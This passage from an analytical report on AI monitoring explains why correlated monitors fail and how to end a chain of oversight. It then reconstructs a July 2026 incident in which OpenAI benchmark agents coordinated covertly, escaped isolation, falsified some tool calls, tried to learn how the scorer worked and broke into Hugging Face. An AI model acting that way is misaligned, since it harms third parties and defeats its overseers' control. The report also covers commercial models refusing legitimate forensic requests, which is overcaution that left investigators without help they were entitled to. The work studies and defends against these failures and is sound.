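These figures don't transfer directly to security monitoring. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and some questions were so ambiguous that the annotators disagreed too. The panel also decided by majority vote, whereas a company can investigate any single alert. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between several models as strong evidence that a session was harmless.

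Buying the second model from a different supplier may help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Changing supplier is still worthwhile, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But the same paper found that more accurate models also share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Newer monitors could therefore each miss fewer problems, but a larger share of the problems one monitor misses could be missed by the others too.

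Changing the data a monitor reads or the method it uses is more promising. A false explanation in a log can mislead any language model that reads it, but it can't change a count of how many invoices a user's reports have exposed. Network records and receipts from the deployment tools also don't depend on what an agent writes about itself. This independence matters more now that OpenAI has reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning (The Stack, September 2026).

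The company can look for shared blind spots by running both monitors on the same seeded incidents. With 60 incidents and a 10% miss rate each, the monitors would jointly miss an average of 0.6 incidents if their misses were independent and 3.3 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Chance could easily hide that difference in such a small test. The details of any joint miss are more useful than the total, because they may show which evidence both monitors lacked.

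### Where the chain of monitors can end

If the second-level monitor is another language-model agent, someone has to check it too. It reads the monitoring agent's reports, which may repeat an attacker's text, and it holds credentials that an attacker can steal. Its failure would be even harder to notice, since the engineer expects to hear from it only when the monitoring agent fails. A third agent above it would have the same weaknesses.

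The company therefore has to end the chain with something that doesn't need another agent to watch it:

| End of the chain | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed checks | Engineers have to update them as the system changes | Harm that nobody wrote a check for |
| Separation of duties | A second administrator, and slower changes | Two people who collude, or one person with both accounts |
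| Human sampling | Staff time | Rare harm outside the sample, or harm the reader doesn't recognise |

Most of the second-level monitor's work needs no language model. Ordinary code can time heartbeats, compare hashes, subtract entry numbers and match alerts to the list of seeded incidents. Prompt injection doesn't work on such code, and an engineer can test nearly everything it does. The code can still crash, so the monitoring agent should watch for its heartbeat. The second-level monitor can also send the engineer a test message at nine every morning. If the message doesn't arrive, the engineer investigates, so no other program has to watch for the failure.

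Shah and Kathrotia simulated 240 agent runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as reusing an old approval or dropping a user's constraint. Fixed checks on detailed records caught 110 of the 120 faults, while a log of tool calls alone revealed only 20. Adding a language model to check the meaning of condensed text raised the total from 110 to 118, and neither version raised a false alarm. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, so a real attacker would probably escape detection more often. Still, the comparison suggests that a company will gain more from better records than from a second model that reads poor ones.

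Fixed checks protect the company only if an attacker can't switch them off. Under separation of duties, nobody who can change production can also change the monitor's rules, the seeded tests or the stored logs, and the person who runs the oversight domain has no write access to production. An attacker then needs two sets of credentials to cause harm and hide it. The same rule applies to agents. The remediation agent, for example, can't be allowed to edit the monitor's configuration, because it would eventually have a plausible reason to clear a failing alert that way.

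Separating control of production from control of oversight is harder for a small company. If only two engineers look after the system, one can administer production and the other oversight, but holidays and illness will force them to share access. An emergency account that notifies both of them whenever someone uses it is a reasonable compromise. The company could also pay an outside firm to hold the logs. Separation also slows repairs, because the on-call engineer can't silence a faulty monitoring rule at 02:00 without waking a colleague.

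People are the best defence against failures that nobody anticipated. Their mistakes also seem to overlap less than models' mistakes do. Kohli measured 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 for models on the same questions. Human reviewers should examine sessions that the monitor cleared, and read the original records instead of the monitor's summaries, which an attacker may have influenced.

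The invoicing company has about twelve incidents a month, so an engineer could read them all in two hours at ten minutes each. A larger company has to sample, and reading sixty random sessions would take ten hours. If one cleared session in 20 is harmful, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one, but if only one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 6%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a monitor has largely stopped working, but it will seldom find a single well-hidden attack. Including more sessions in which an agent changed production would improve the odds of finding the most damaging attacks.

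Random selection also avoids a weakness of the approval screens that Nguyen and colleagues describe, which is that attackers can send dangerous requests at busy times. They can't use timing in the same way against a reviewer who picks past sessions at random and reads them at a quiet hour.

### When another layer isn't worth adding

A second monitor needs little extra computing power if it reads only the first monitor's activity. At OpenAI's rate, where monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power of the system being monitored, the second monitor would add about 4%, or another 20% if it reread everything the first one had read.

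Delay can be an important constraint on adding monitors. Ge tested a four-layer system that checked each tool call before it ran. The median call took about 980 milliseconds, of which all the layers except the language-model judge took only about 18. Running a second judge after the first would nearly double the delay, while adding another fixed check would hardly change it.

Adding a second judge that can raise alarms on its own also adds more false alarms for the engineer to check. Ge calculated that if 1% of calls were attacks, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be genuine. The company could require both judges to agree before alerting the engineer, but then an attacker would need to deceive only one.

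Every layer also needs credentials, updates and its own tests. A monitor that reads full traces creates another copy of both tenants' data, and a monitor that can pause repairs gives an attacker another way to prolong an outage. The engineer who maintains the first monitor may also become less careful, assuming that the second will catch its mistakes.

Before adding a monitor, the invoicing company should test it on the seeded incidents and real failures that the existing checks missed. If the monitor misses them too, the company would be better off spending the money on a new source of records or on having an engineer read records for an hour each week. If it catches them, the company should still give it only the permissions it needs to do so, which will usually be to read one kind of record and alert a person.

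## Which controls failed and which held in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, hundreds of them exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into the production clusters of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

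Both companies have published detailed accounts, mainly OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Outside evidence is narrower. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and the investigators did not assess how well its safeguards worked. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but conclusions about the controls depend mostly on each company's own disclosures.

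### Matching the dates and counts

| Date (UTC) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | |
| 26 June to 6 July | Agents take over a shared package service, and OpenAI rebuilds it | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | |
| 9 July | Agents take over a code-testing application on an outside cloud service | The record of attacker actions begins |
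| 10 July | An agent shares 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials | |
| 11 July | | A server discloses production credentials at 04:38, and agents run commands by 16:07 |
| 12 July | | Agents have administrator access beyond the first cluster |
| 13 July | | The security team cuts access, and the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI receives an alert, finds the connection and discloses it | |

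Hugging Face's record covers about four and a half days, but the early actions took place on the outside application. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That figure fits the time OpenAI gives for the first disclosure of credentials.

The two sources report different figures because they counted different things. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 attacker actions and attributes them to one "agent". Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face probably describes one agent because, from outside, it could not tell the separate runs apart.

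OpenAI dates the July message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date it to that evening. The two times probably refer to different boards, because Wijk and colleagues also mention a less important board that began about five hours before the main one. The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period because almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

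The sources still disagree on two points of timing. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the takeover of the outside application at 04:01 on 9 July, but the first command OpenAI confirms there is at 08:30. Hugging Face worked from logs on that application, which slightly favours the earlier time. OpenAI's report dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's conference presentation.

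The accounts also differ on the agents' purpose. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agents expected to find the benchmark's solutions there. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the expected answer for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI apparently never implemented.

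### How isolated agents came to share a message board

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package repository it ran inside its research environment. The agents shared one installation, and many used the same login. The repository did not separate users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others had fetched and leave text for them to read.

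The first message came from an agent that couldn't find a file it needed for a training task. Other agents found the notes and began to reply. After agents gained administrator control of the repository in June, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new workloads. But by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names. Wijk and colleagues explain that this took only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

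Removing the shared login therefore left the channel open. A separate repository for each run, or one that agents could only read, would probably have closed it, but neither company has published a test of the same agents under those conditions.

Many of the agents that joined were stuck. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little working time left to risk their own tasks in experiments for the group.

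Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so an instruction to stay within those tasks would have been a weak control.

Verified identity would have helped less here than in an ordinary attack because the recipients cooperated willingly, even though the agents used names they had invented and no message carried proof of a person's authority. The invoicing company's deployment tools can reject an unauthorised command, but nothing makes its diagnosis agent ignore a note that another agent leaves in the incident records. The company has to restrict who can write to shared storage and monitor what agents write there.

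### A permitted service became the way out

OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one direct attempt to reach the internet, which an agent made on 9 July after taking control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which could fetch material from outside.

The egress control covered the agents' machines but left an indirect route out through Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use. An independent firewall layer limiting Artifactory to approved package sources would probably have stopped much of this traffic, even after agents had found flaws in Artifactory.

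OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines, with separate network limits around each sandbox and around the cluster. OpenAI also aims to prevent compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

### The warnings OpenAI received

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

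Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. This time responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took Artifactory offline and blocked the flaw they had found. But the incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Detection worked in June and early July, but the decision about what to do next failed. Responders already had evidence of agents coordinating outside their intended environment, so a more sensitive detector might have made little difference. OpenAI's later plan addresses that failure by setting triggers for escalation, naming the teams that must take part, and clarifying who may stop an evaluation.

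OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations. The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt repository. It concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that was not part of the route into Hugging Face.

Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In the five and a half hours before that, agents gained full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security sensors. Some agents had recovered a token-signing key that earlier runs had left in readable storage. The key let them issue themselves new administrator tokens, so the access obtained in the earlier runs continued after those runs ended.

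The records were also less reliable than they looked. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reports that the falsification attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same attack.

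### From one machine to several clusters

Hugging Face has to open datasets that strangers upload. Its software restricted which remote addresses a dataset could refer to but, according to noze, not which local files. A malicious dataset could therefore make a processing server disclose its own production credentials. A second flaw let agents run commands on these servers, and they eventually did so on 41 of them.

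The damage then spread through credentials that gave each compromised program too much access:

- **Machine identity.** A program that processed datasets could obtain the credentials of the whole machine and act under that identity.
- **Token-signing key.** The key was among secrets that agents could read, so they could create valid tokens without stealing more of them.
- **Shared administrator access.** A provisioning error had given one shared connector full administrative rights over several clusters.
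- **Private network.** A stolen key admitted an outside machine to the company's internal network, where it could reach 181 devices.
- **Code repositories.** An application's credentials allowed changes to source code as well as reading it.

Short token lifetimes offered no protection once the signing key was exposed. The shared administrator access mattered even more. noze argues that the chain broke "on identities, not on code", and the shared connector is good evidence for that view. On Hugging Face's side, the agents spent most of their effort using access that the systems accepted as valid.

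Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* similarly argues that every step had a long-established equivalent. That describes the Hugging Face side well, but it understates what happened at OpenAI, where agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, although the categories of attack were old.

Some limits held. One agent obtained a machine's credentials and could read information about that machine, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Correct permissions contained that agent, but other agents had found a more powerful account. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, changed one and opened a draft request to merge the change. This triggered an automated build that ran a small test of outside access, but nobody merged or released the change.

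According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches in its review. That appears to contradict OpenAI's account of a modified repository. The most likely explanation is that the review covers what remained after the branch was deleted, though neither company states this.

The published accounts agree that public models and released software were not altered. However, OpenAI reports that a private 731 MB benchmark file was downloaded from a user's account, which casts doubt on noze's conclusion that customer and partner data were unaffected. It is therefore safer to claim only that the public models and software were unaltered.

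Egress control at Hugging Face had much the same weakness as OpenAI's. When direct outbound traffic was blocked, agents relayed it through an application on Hugging Face's own platform. They also exchanged commands and results through public datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored report, catalogued 544 objects from two such dataset repositories, which gives some outside support for the companies' accounts of 11 and 12 July. An allowlist of reputable destinations would have permitted much of this traffic.

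For the invoicing company, the closest equivalent is a service that opens files uploaded by tenants. That service should have its own identity and no access to the machine's credentials, signing keys or code repositories. A malicious file might still compromise the service, but the compromise would expose far less of production.

### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system with finding the intrusion. A language model helped sort security telemetry, and the combination of several signals identified the compromise. But according to noze's report on the later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, the system rated them too low, and while the attack was running nobody recognised that they were connected.

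Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals only near the end, but this is an inference. The first credentials leaked early on a Saturday, and the last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, nearly 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that limited weekend cover contributed to the delay, although the company does not say when a person first began to investigate.

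The drop in actions before Monday is poor evidence that the defence was working. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 the next day. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators they identified, had ended for unknown reasons by the morning of 12 July, before Hugging Face stopped the attack.

### Why commercial models refused the forensic work

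Hugging Face used language models again to reconstruct the attack, because thousands of actions were too many to examine by hand. It first sent the evidence to commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

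Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines so that the evidence and stolen credentials could stay inside the company. It estimates that AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It does not say how much time it lost to refusals, which delayed the investigation but not the first detection.

The choice of model affected how many of the exposed secrets the investigators could find. The agents had disguised much of their stored data, and a simple search found only 25% of the secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that replaced only the credentials from the first search would have left most of the stolen ones usable. The invoicing company should choose a model for this work in advance and test it on recorded attack data, because if the model refuses during an incident, there will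 be little time to set up another.

### The September incident and what carries over to other companies

In a separate incident in September 2026, a model reached the internet from an isolated training environment, two months after OpenAI had removed the package repository behind the July message board. Monitors flagged the incident within minutes, so detection had improved greatly since July, but isolation had failed again.

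Neither event shows how often an ordinary company's agents would do something similar. The July agents had reduced safeguards, their task was to attack software, and in many cases they had no legitimate way to finish it. OpenAI had also trained the main model for persistence and launched tens of thousands of runs. In OpenAI's later tests, adding the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they are a good reason not to treat the July behaviour as typical.

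The failures at Hugging Face carry over more readily to other attacks, because an exposed signing key or an account with excessive rights would have helped a human attacker too. The case cannot establish which single repair would have prevented the intrusion, because the agents kept looking for other routes and nobody has repeated the attack with one control changed.

### The controls at both companies

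| Control | State in July | Outcome | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: separation of agents | Shared package repository | Failed, and agents exchanged messages and files | Removed the repository from this environment |
| OpenAI: egress control | Blocked direct traffic but left an indirect route | Held against a direct attempt, then failed | Two independent layers of network isolation |
| OpenAI: response to alerts | Alerts worked, but staff let evaluations continue or resume | Failed before the attack | Escalation triggers and clearer authority to stop work |
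| OpenAI: misalignment monitoring | Not running on these evaluations | Provided no protection | Extended to training and evaluation of frontier models |
| Hugging Face: handling of uploaded datasets | Incomplete checks on what datasets could access | Failed, and servers disclosed secrets and ran commands | Closed the code-execution paths |
| Hugging Face: machine identity | Available to programs processing datasets | Failed overall, though permissions contained one agent | Blocked programs' access to machine credentials |
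| Hugging Face: signing key and shared administrator account | Readable key and excessive rights | Failed, and access spread between systems | Replaced affected credentials and tightened cluster controls |
| Hugging Face: changes to source code | Stolen credentials allowed writing | Partly held, with no merge or release | Revoked affected credentials |
| Hugging Face: anomaly detection | Running, but rated alerts too low | Detected the intrusion late | Serious alerts reach staff within minutes every day |
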